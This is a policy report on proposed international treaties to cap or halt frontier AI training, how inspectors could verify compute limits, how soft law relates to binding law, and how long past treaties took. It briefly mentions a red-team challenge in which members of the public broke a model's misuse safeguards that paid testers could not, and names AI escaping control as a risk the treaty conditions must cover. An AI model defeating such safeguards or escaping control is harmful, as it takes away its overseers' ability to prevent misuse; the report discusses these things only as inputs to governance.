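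The conditional treaty would be the least burdensome option if most large models turned out to be safe, but it relies on tests that nobody knows how to make dependable. Scholefield and colleagues accept that evaluations can't certify a model as safe, since nobody can foresee every way it might cause harm. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic ran into the same problem with its biology tests. When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under this draft, the safety institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable, so most of that burden falls on the developer.

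A compute cap avoids that judgement, but how easily it can be enforced depends on what it covers. Miotti's cap covers possession and use, so it would outlaw existing models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that these took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Anyone can download them, so no government could collect every copy. The later draft lets people keep using existing models and stops only new training above the cap, which seems much easier to enforce.

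The two caps also differ in who has to join. Miotti's treaty would enter into force sixty days after any two states ratified it. No single country could block it, but two countries without a frontier developer could bring it into force without affecting frontier development. Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China, which would govern the agreement through an Executive Council. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a halt by just those two countries would gain a couple of years.

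### How quickly a compute cap wears out

A fixed compute cap weakens as algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

If the computation required for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that requires *C* operations today will require *C* / *g*^*t* after *t* years. The requirement falls tenfold in log 10 / log *g* years. With *g* = 3, a model that initially required 10^25 FLOP would require 10^24 after about 2.1 years. With *g* = 6, the same fall would take about 1.3 years.

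| Years after the start | Computation at the start that a fixed cap of 10^24 is then worth, *g* = 3 | The same, *g* = 6 | Cap needed to hold capability constant, *g* = 3 | The same, *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
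| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

At the slower rate, developers could train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 within the cap after about fifteen months. After five years, the cap would allow models that would have needed 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Miotti proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 2023, and Scher and colleagues proposed the same number two years later, when that much compute could train a model that would have needed about nine times as much in 2023.

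A fixed cap on training computation would still slow AI progress. Ansari reports that the computation used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from better methods, this makes training about twelve times more effective each year. Under a fixed cap, only the threefold gain would remain, so a tenfold improvement would take about 25 months instead of 11. A fixed cap therefore suits a government that wants a few more years to prepare, but not one that wants to prevent a certain capability permanently.

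To hold capability constant, members would have to keep lowering the cap. Miotti's text has them review it at least once a year, but in a year the cap could become three times too loose, or six times at the faster rate. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal to revise thresholds every couple of months, which would keep the error to about 20% at the slower rate and 35% at the faster one. Miotti's text includes no voting rule for the yearly conference, so a few reluctant members might delay a reduction until an agency existed to take over the task.

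Members would also need to know how far to lower the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest measuring this with a broad set of capability tests. If a score that once took 10^24 FLOP became possible with half as much, the cap could be halved, with a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. However, a developer who discovers a more efficient method has a good reason to hide it, since reporting it would lower the developer's own cap.

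Even a cap that falls on schedule eventually covers ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. To give the same protection at the slower rate, that limit would have to fall to five chips after one year, one after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

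This is why they also want to restrict research on better algorithms, although they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could monitor compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. If this slowed algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, the computing power needed for a given capability would take almost nine years to fall tenfold, instead of two.

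The restriction would have to stop sudden jumps as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. One such discovery could undo almost two years of reductions at once. A method is also easier to hide than a data centre, so the restriction seems to be the least enforceable part of the draft, even though the cap depends on it.

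Some gains don't show up in training computation. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, usually takes less than 1% of the original computation. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or run a finished model for longer on each problem. Models above 10^24 FLOP already exist and could supply those answers, so a treaty that counts only the first stage of training would miss many of these gains.

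### What inspectors could check

To support a cap, a chip register would show which chips exist, inspections would show where they are, and workload checks would show what they are running.

A register gives each advanced chip an identity number and records every transfer. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips of this class in 2023, according to Ansari, so new production is fairly easy to track. Chips sold before the register began are harder to track. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, 10,000 hidden chips, the lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

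Scher and colleagues want governments to find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and spying. They don't trust voluntary declarations, because each superpower would assume the other was hiding some of its chips.

Inspectors can already visit data centres, although periodic visits miss whatever happens between them. They can concentrate on large data centres because, at the same speed, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Heat and power consumption can reveal a large undeclared site, but they can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often such methods raise false alarms.

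A developer might avoid large sites by spreading a training run over many small ones. Companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and in one case the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training. If it can, inspections will become much less useful.

Workload checks try to detect training from a computer's behaviour. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if forbidden runs were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs are large training runs, and that the classifier misses 5% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other jobs. It would catch 95 large training runs and raise 495 false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested these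 classifiers against developers who disguise their work.

Developers can also split a training run into pieces. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which could appear in the records as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Monitoring starts at that level in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. Inspectors would have to combine records from different companies to notice the split.

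For a stronger check, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors could then rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. Researchers have not yet made this secure or efficient enough for frontier models. It also can't cover chips that the inspectors don't know about, so the system depends on finding the hardware first.

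### Hardware for three layers of rules

Ansari examined twenty ways to enforce AI rules through hardware and matched them to three layers: a country's own regulation, agreements between two countries, and a multilateral treaty. Ansari also rated each one as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering work but no new research), requiring research and development, or speculative.

| Layer | Mechanism | Rating |
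|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Cloud companies' usage records, and their power to refuse service | Currently deployable |
| Domestic | Workload classifiers | Currently deployable with a cooperative data centre; near-term against evasion |
| Domestic | Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Domestic | Licences for large training runs | Currently deployable as a reporting duty; R&D if chips enforce them |
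| Bilateral | Export controls | Currently deployable |
| Bilateral | Chip location checks | Near-term in software; R&D in hardware |
| Bilateral | Proof from the chip that it is running approved software | Near-term for commercial use; R&D against a hostile state |
| Bilateral | Disabling chips remotely | R&D; speculative politically |
| Bilateral and multilateral | Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Currently deployable in part; near-term as a full system |
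| Multilateral | Physical inspections | Currently deployable |
| Multilateral | Operation counters on chips, proof of training, sealed monitoring processors, off-switches | R&D |

Chip location checks are one mechanism that is nearly ready. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The checks would help show that a chip had not gone to a banned country, but they wouldn't show what its owner was using it for.

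A treaty needs the least mature mechanisms because its members trust each other least. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. These mechanisms rely on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks this concentration might end as early as 2032 or last until about 2036.

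These ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, so a chipmaker with private prototypes could be further along. A treaty would not have to wait for the new chips. Scher and colleagues would begin with human inspectors who have continuous access to the hardware, and replace some of the inspectors as the technology improved. Starting this way would be quicker, but it would expose far more of each company's and country's secrets.

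### How an agreement could end

A treaty that halts AI "until it is safe" needs a way to decide when AI is safe. Finke looked at earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defines what success would bring the agreement to an end. They mainly set terms for members that want to leave before then.

Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a cap on four counts: how well they track the real risk, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A fixed date is easy to verify and has precedents, but it tracks risk badly, and companies could spend the last year preparing to restart. A period without AI accidents is easy to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. Such a period would also provide little evidence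 about more powerful models that nobody had been allowed to build.

Progress in safety research and in society's preparations tracks the risk best, but experts may disagree about whether there has been enough of it. For example, a test of resistance to misuse might require that nobody can make a model produce harmful output. In one such exercise, paid testers spent 3,000 hours on a system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

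Finke recommends setting the conditions for relaxing the cap later. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked them out. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. Unlike the ozone convention, this agreement would impose limits before its members had made the difficult decisions.

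If members disagree, a country that wants to resume could refuse an extension under Finke's terms. Under Miotti's, the cap stays until an agency has compelling evidence that people can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. A government that is unsure about the danger would sign Finke's version more readily, but a company would have more reason to wait for it to end. As a compromise, Finke suggests letting the treaty move to its next phase once certain members agree.

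The notice period for leaving involves a similar trade-off. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider began to catch up. But any member could also use those four months to prepare a large training run. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns, required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone in 1936.

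### Objections to a cap or halt

The most practical objection is that a state would cheat. If it secretly kept training while its rivals stopped, it could gain a decisive lead, so the others might not accept even a small chance of missing it. Scher and colleagues reply that a frontier project needs thousands of chips, a lot of power and scarce experts, and that several kinds of checks together would probably reveal it. They admit that success is hard to predict. Leaders might have to choose between tolerating a possible secret project and abandoning the treaty.

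Open defection is harder to prevent because the draft lets countries keep their chips. If members dismantled their chips and chip factories, a country that defected might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rejected this option partly because it would also end safe uses of AI. The draft's sanctions begin with diplomacy and economic pressure, but its wording seems to allow sabotage or military force. Such threats might deter a small country but would be far less credible against the United States or China, whose compliance matters most.

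Some people fear that a halt would give governments too much power, because officials would track researchers, watch data centres and decide which training could go ahead. Chips that can be disabled from abroad would especially worry importing countries, and Ansari expects those countries to resist. One possible safeguard is to require several governments to approve any shutdown.

Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison works only if someone builds a superintelligence that obeys them, which Scher and colleagues think unlikely with current methods. Their better argument is that lawmakers can limit inspectors' powers in advance, while nobody has a plan for limiting the owner of a superintelligence. Still, a body run by two governments would need more outside supervision than their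 summary provides.

A halt would also give up benefits, such as new medicines that more capable models might help find. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models in use and exempt safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but their main argument is that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. A reader who thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller could reasonably want a shorter halt, or none.

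Vague definitions are easier to fix. Miotti counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a literal reading would leave out most of the computation. The ban on human-level AI has no test for when a system reaches that level. Scher and colleagues leave many technical details to annexes that governments would have to negotiate. The definition of forbidden research will probably be the hardest to write, because an idea that makes a medical model cheaper can also make a frontier model stronger.

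Critics also doubt that a halt needs to last for decades. Some companies hope AI systems will do much of the safety research, which could shorten the halt. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both trustworthy and capable enough. They concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they would rather prepare for a long one that leaders could shorten. That seems sensible if a panel reviews the evidence regularly. Without reviews, a temporary halt could easily become permanent because nobody wanted responsibility for ending it.

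### Who would have to agree

The governments and companies that a cap would most limit don't support one. The White House rejects global governance of AI, and China and Russia have joined it in endorsing the light-touch Carolina Principles. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop.

Company leaders are more divided. Amodei opposes a halt, though not all limits. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, he and the head of Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to Finke. Their doubts are partly self-fulfilling, since governments are less likely to attempt a treaty that the leading developers call unrealistic. OpenAI's leaders would rather the companies agreed on limits among themselves.

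Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which could include the incident channel between the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues would begin with incident reports, security audits and identity checks on cloud customers, which a country can introduce by itself. They expect support for a treaty to grow mainly after people see concrete harm. Waiting for such harm would be dangerous if the first serious accident were also the worst, but the accidents of 2026 did lead two American companies to pause some of their work.

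### Dates

| Date | Compute cap (Miotti) | Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Halt on superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Time-limited cap (Finke) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | None known; researcher's draft November 2023 | None known; researchers' outline March 2025 | None known; researchers' draft November 2025 | None known; researcher's outline July 2026 |
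| Start of drafting or talks | No talks between states | No talks between states | No talks between states | No talks between states |
| Adoption | None | None | None | None |
| Entry into force | None | None | None | None |
| First day of enforceability | None | None | None | None |
| First enforcement action | None | None | None | None |

No government is known to have proposed any of these drafts, so their lead time has not started. If it were counted from the first researcher's draft, it would be three years so far.

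## Whether weaker rules lead to stronger ones

Supporters of a treaty on frontier AI often propose starting with smaller measures, such as incident reports and voluntary standards, and adding binding limits later. Some scholars think weak rules tend to lead to stronger ones, while others think they remove the pressure to make stronger ones.

### Soft law as a step

Abbott and Snidal took a middle position in 2000. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, quote their view that soft law is sometimes a "way station" to harder law but is often preferable in its own right. Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, later described three routes to stronger cooperation:

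- States sign a framework convention and add precise limits later, as they did for the ozone layer.
- A few states accept a rule and others join over time. The Partial Test Ban Treaty began with three governments, and more than a hundred others have joined since.
- States adopt a text without legal force and later make its contents binding. The eleven principles on autonomous weapons could become an example, but have not done so yet.

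David Trubek and his co-authors, whom Shaffer and Pollack also discuss, explain why nonbinding standards might lead to binding rules. Governments compare results, review each other's work and exchange good practices, so they learn what works and build trust. Once they are less uncertain and more of them agree, they can make the standards binding.

AI offers some evidence that weaker rules lead to stronger ones. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system in its non-binding principles, which have 47 adherents according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use nearly the same definition. Voluntary testing has also produced knowledge that legislators can use. Anthropic found that quick biology tests were not enough to determine whether a model was dangerous, which legislators ought to know before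 they make such a test the trigger for a legal duty.

Al Ramiah and colleagues expect soft law to build the norms and trust that AI treaties would need. Two of their models are Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporting countries coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology. Both show that people can coordinate without a treaty. But neither has led to one, though the Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996, so they are weak evidence that soft law leads to binding law.

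### Soft law as a substitute

The opposite theory is that weaker rules make stronger ones less likely, mostly by reducing political pressure. If companies appear to be dealing with a problem, voters may stop demanding a law and officials may stop preparing one. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

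Later studies of the public had different results. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, report that a company's announcement of a practice can increase support for a law requiring it, depending on people's political views. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two randomised experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In one, telling some participants about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on their support for bottle deposit laws.

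The other experiment concerned Walmart's efforts to protect bees from certain insecticides. Participants who read about these efforts supported regulation more, by about 3 points out of 100. They thought Walmart was less likely to oppose regulation, which was associated with greater support. They also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with lower support. When Kim and colleagues repeated Malhotra's test of action by a whole industry, they found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that the experiment had worked as intended, support fell by less than 2 points.

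Company promises probably do little to reduce public demand for AI laws. A seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that people on average prefer governments, rather than private bodies, to have authority over AI, although Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation and respondents in India and South Africa had no clear preference. The survey did not test whether pledges affected these views.

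However, Kim and colleagues studied only the public, so they did not test the effect on activists and officials that Malhotra and colleagues found. That effect may matter more, because activists and officials have more influence over whether a bill gets written. In 2023, for example, France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct to binding duties, though they did not prevail. The recombinant DNA halt may have had a similar effect on Congress.

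### Soft law against hard law

Shaffer and Pollack argue that both theories overlook that states can also use soft law to weaken hard law they dislike. This happens mainly when powerful states disagree about what the rule should be. Suppose a common standard is worth 10 to each of two states, and a state that has to replace its existing rules loses 6. Both would gain from an agreement, but each wants the other to change its rules. Inspections would not settle this dispute, because neither state is trying to cheat.

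In such disputes, states look for the forum that favours them most. Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the conflict between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) found that, in debates over humanitarian intervention, states and other groups also used non-binding statements to undermine established law on the use of force.

The Carolina Principles could have a similar effect on AI regulation. They advise governments against creating new AI regulators. France, Germany and Italy endorsed them, even though the EU's AI Office already supervises general-purpose models. Companies that object to strict enforcement of the AI Act can now cite those governments' endorsement.

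### How the cases turned out

The nine cases contain examples of hardening and of failure to harden, and some of them belong in more than one group.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| A pledge became a legal duty | Company safety frameworks, which three American states now require from large developers; voluntary testing of the strongest models, which the EU AI Act made compulsory |
| A weaker arrangement led to a binding treaty | The ozone convention, which gained a protocol with limits; the nuclear test halt, which a partial ban followed; the IAEA's early inspections, which the NPT made compulsory for most members |
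| A pledge led to regulation but no statute | The recombinant DNA halt, which the NIH guidelines replaced |
| A declaration, talks or public appeals led to no treaty | The AI summits; the autonomous weapons talks; the US–China incident channel; the calls for a halt behind the draft treaties |
| A treaty is still waiting to take effect | The Council of Europe's convention, on which work began before the first AI summit |
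| No softer rule came first | The chip export controls |

The groups differ most clearly in whose consent the stronger rule needed. California could bind OpenAI without its agreement, and the NIH could attach conditions to its grants. But Russia and the United States can each block a protocol on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and neither would be bound by one it declined to join. Legal power alone isn't enough, though, since Congress could have regulated all recombinant DNA research and chose not to.

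The content of the weaker rule also seems to matter. Company frameworks were specific enough for a legislature to refer to, while the principles on autonomous weapons prohibited nothing. Legislators also took up the less demanding promises more readily. California made companies publish and follow a framework, but it did not require a pledge to pause, and Anthropic dropped its own pledge less than five months after the law was signed. The ozone treaty is the main exception, because it forced companies to give up profitable products. By then the largest producers wanted common rules, which fits Shaffer and Pollack's view that soft and hard law support each other when powerful states agree.

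Nine cases can't prove that any of these differences caused the outcomes. The cases are well known and were chosen because they are instructive, so they may not be typical. They also differ in too many ways. Four yes-or-no factors, such as whether the great powers agreed or whether a substitute existed, can combine in sixteen ways, more than the number of cases. The cases aren't independent either, since Illinois and New York copied California.

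A law that follows a pledge may not have resulted from it. The Commission proposed the AI Act more than two years before the White House pledges, and fear of powerful models after ChatGPT may have produced both the pledges and the later laws. Some of the failures may also be temporary, because the first AI summit took place only three years ago.

Even when a pledge becomes law, the law may not change what anyone does. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, cited by Shaffer and Pollack, distinguishes compliance from effectiveness. For example, a company that would have published its framework anyway complies with California's law without changing its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess in detail how the new laws affect risk management or actual harm.

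### How the layers connect in law

A statute can give a weak rule legal force by referring to it rather than replacing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies two cases involving company frameworks: California's law and the EU's code of practice, whose signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office. Legislators must choose whether to refer to a fixed edition of a document, which may become outdated, or, as California did, to its current version, which lets the document's authors change what the law requires.

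A statute can also presume that a company following a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, as the EU AI Act does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a voluntary code for companies as regulation only if following it creates a presumption of conformity with a legal duty already in force. The EU's own codes of practice create no such presumption. Companies can choose whether to sign them but must meet the legal duties behind them either way, as the Commission wrote of its code on labelling AI-generated content in a statement quoted in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025).

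Treaties usually reach companies through domestic law, as the Council of Europe's convention will through the AI Act. This saves legislators from writing the same rules twice, but the treaty's practical effect then depends on laws that each party can change.

Finally, a higher layer of rules can displace a lower one, though *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that generally only Congress can displace American state laws.

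### Problems that layering causes

Several authorities can impose the same duty in slightly different forms, as California, New York and Illinois do with their deadlines for incident reports. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes similar overlaps among voluntary standards and certificates, and recommends that laws refer to shared technical standards. For incident reports, the best shared standard would be a single form that every authority accepts, with the shortest deadline applying. California's law already lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

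Layers can also leave gaps when each excludes a subject that another is supposed to cover. The Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence, the EU AI Act exempts military systems, and talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty limiting their use, though existing laws of war still apply. Drafters could reduce such gaps by attaching conditions to exemptions. The convention does this for research, which loses its exemption if tests could interfere with human rights. A defence exemption could apply only where another binding rule covers the system, though military powers would probably resist this.

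When several forums deal with the same subject, governments can favour the least demanding one. The United States declined to sign the Paris declaration on AI and later won the G20's support for its own light-touch principles. Governments that dislike the existing forums can also create a new one. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper on the body China launched that year, calls this "competitive regime creation", a term from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. It also cites a study of more than a hundred AI governance institutions that found no hierarchy among them and little division of labour.

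Merging forums is one remedy. The Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative launched in 2020, became part of the OECD in July 2024. But a merger removes duplication more easily than it resolves disagreement, and competing forums can try out different rules. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Klein and Patrick to let states join different initiatives, starting with non-binding agreements. This could work for research and technical standards, but a limit on dangerous models would need something closer to the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, which made staying outside expensive.

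A higher layer can also make a weak rule hard to improve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six measures of governance, partly because the laboratories define the risks and choose the tests themselves. A law that turns such commitments into duties keeps that weakness unless it adds outside standards. If Congress then barred states from going further, as the FRONTIER Act would on transparency, audits and incident reports, a state that found the audits too weak could not strengthen them.

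Trahan's proposal to make the federal rule a minimum is the best remedy for this, because a state could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. Companies would still face some differences between states, but Congress could limit the paperwork by letting them use one set of documents for the common duties and file separate ones only for a state's additional requirements.

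## Why the rules took months, years or decades

How long a rule takes, and whether it ever becomes binding, depends partly on whose consent it needs. The table orders the cases by lead time, which is the time from the first formal proposal until the rule could first be enforced. "Due" marks dates still to come, and lead times for rules not yet enforceable are counted up to December 2026.

| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Enforceable | Lead time | Longest stage |
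|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls of October 2022 | 7 Oct 2022 | 7 Oct 2022 | 7–21 Oct 2022 | 7–21 Oct 2022 | Up to 2 weeks | Phasing in |
| California SB 53 | Jan 2025 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | 12 months | Passing the law, almost 9 months |
| New York RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 (due) | Jan 2027 (due) | 22 months | Signature to effect, about 12 months |
| NIH guidelines | Jul 1974 | Jun 1976 | Jun 1976 | Jun 1976 | 23 months | Drafting after Asilomar, 16 months |
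| Landmine ban | Oct 1996 | Sep 1997 | Mar 1999 | Mar 1999 | 2 years 5 months | Ratification, 17 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Dec 1953 | Oct 1956 | Jul 1957 | Jul 1957 | 3 years 7 months | Drafting, about 2 years |
| Cluster munitions ban | Nov 2006 | May 2008 | Aug 2010 | Aug 2010 | 3 years 8 months | Ratification, 2 years 2 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Apr 2021 | Jun 2024 | Aug 2024 | Aug 2026 | 5 years 3 months | Passing the law, 3 years 2 months |
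| Montreal Protocol | 1983 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | Jul 1989 | About 6 years | Before talks on limits, at least 3 years |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Apr 2021 | Jun 2024 | Aug 2024 | Dec 2027 (due) | 6 years 7 months | Adoption to enforceability, 3 years 5 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in products | Apr 2021 | Jun 2024 | Aug 2024 | Aug 2028 (due) | 7 years 3 months | Adoption to enforceability, 4 years 1 month |
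| Ozone convention | May 1981 | Mar 1985 | Sep 1988 | Sep 1988 | 7 years 4 months | Ratification, 3 years 6 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1955 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | Oct 1963 | About 8 years | Talks, 4 years 9 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Oct 1958 | Jun 1968 | Mar 1970 | Mar 1970 | 11 years 5 months | Before drafting, 6 to 7 years |
| US–China incident channel | Sep 2026 | In principle, Sep 2026 | None | None | About 3 months so far | Talks |
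| Council of Europe AI convention | 2019 | May 2024 | None | None | About 7 years so far | Before drafting, about 3 years |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Nov 2013 | None | None | None | 13 years so far | Talks, more than 12 years |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1993 | Sep 1996 | None | None | 33 years so far | Ratification, 30 years |

The table omits company pledges, because none became enforceable, and the draft treaties on frontier AI, because no government is known to have proposed one.

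The seven finished treaties have a median lead time of about six years. That figure understates how long treaties take because it leaves out those that stalled. Adding the AI convention, the autonomous weapons talks and the comprehensive test ban raises the median to more than seven years, however long those three eventually take. In four of the seven finished treaties, governments spent longest on the stages before they adopted a text, but most research on treaty speed covers only the stages after adoption.

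### How other treaties compare

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit group that works on intellectual property, listed 50 agreements with their dates of adoption and entry into force. The 29 on intellectual property took an average of 4.1 years to enter into force after adoption. The other 21, on subjects from outer space to tobacco, took an average of 3.4 years, with a median of 1.9. The table gives 2009 instead of 1999 as the year the landmine ban entered into force. Correcting this lowers the average for those 21 agreements to 2.9 years and the median to 1.8.

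KEI doesn't say how it chose the agreements, and its averages are probably too low because they leave out four that were not yet in force. The list still helps in judging whether the Council of Europe's AI convention, adopted 31 months ago, is unusually slow. Of the 19 agreements outside intellectual property for which KEI gives a time, 13 took effect in less than 31 months and six took longer, so the convention is slow but not exceptional.

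Other researchers chose their samples more systematically:

- Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, took 61 multilateral environmental treaties that European countries entered into between 1972 and 1992. She measured the years from adoption to entry into force, and tested whether wealth, quality of life, research spending and public concern were linked to faster acceptance. A European sample can't show how poorer regions behave.
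- Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, used more than 2,500 of the roughly 2,700 bilateral investment treaties that governments had signed since the late 1950s. Both partners ratified about half of these within two years. At the end of 2005, a quarter of all those signed had still not entered into force.
- Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, began with 76 treaties from 1990 to 2005 that were open to every state, addressed a global concern and broke new ground. They dropped some, including those without separate steps for signature and ratification, and studied 52.
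- Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, looked at the talks themselves. They took regional trade agreements that governments had signed and reported to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and searched news reports for the start of each negotiation. The 88 agreements in their sample, from 1988 to 2009, took 28 months on average to negotiate. Talks that failed are not in the sample, so the average for all trade talks would be longer.

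### What causes the delay

Disputed facts delayed the ozone treaties. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and agreed limits, though governments accepted the Montreal limits before scientists had established what was thinning the ozone over Antarctica. Settling the facts may be harder for AI, because much of the disagreement is about models that nobody has built yet.

Definitions take longest when a great deal depends on them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defined nuclear-weapon states as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which left little to argue about. Delegates to the autonomous weapons talks argued for years over the word "lethal", partly because the definition would determine whose weapons a treaty covered. Borrowing an accepted definition saves time, and both the EU and the Council of Europe borrowed the OECD's definition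 of AI.

Talks tend to take longer when more parties are involved. Moser and Rose estimated that the hazard rate, the chance that talks still under way will end in a deal in the next short period, is proportional to *N*^−0.642, where *N* is the number of parties. Doubling the parties therefore multiplies this chance by about 0.64. Having members from more than one region multiplies it by e^−0.687, or about 0.50. In any given month, four countries from different regions would thus be about a third as likely as two neighbours to finish. Richer countries and those more open to trade tended to finish sooner.

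World trade talks have also slowed as membership grew. The first round, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the round that began in 1986 had 123 and took 91 months. The number of participants can't be the whole explanation, though, because two rounds with 26 participants each, in the 1950s and early 1960s, took 16 and 22 months.

A consensus rule lets the most reluctant state set the pace, as in the autonomous weapons talks, but critics tend to overlook that it can also encourage states to sign. Elsig and Milewicz argue that under consensus every diplomat has a reason to propose wording, and others can't easily ignore it. Diplomats who helped write a text then have a personal stake in it and encourage their governments to sign. In the data, states that took a larger part in negotiations were more likely to sign.

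States can be quick to sign a treaty but slow to ratify it, because ratification depends on people at home who had no part in the talks. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of states that had signed a UN convention against the financing of terrorism rose from 42 to 131, but many of them took much longer to ratify it. The AI convention has a similar gap, with 21 signatories and one ratification.

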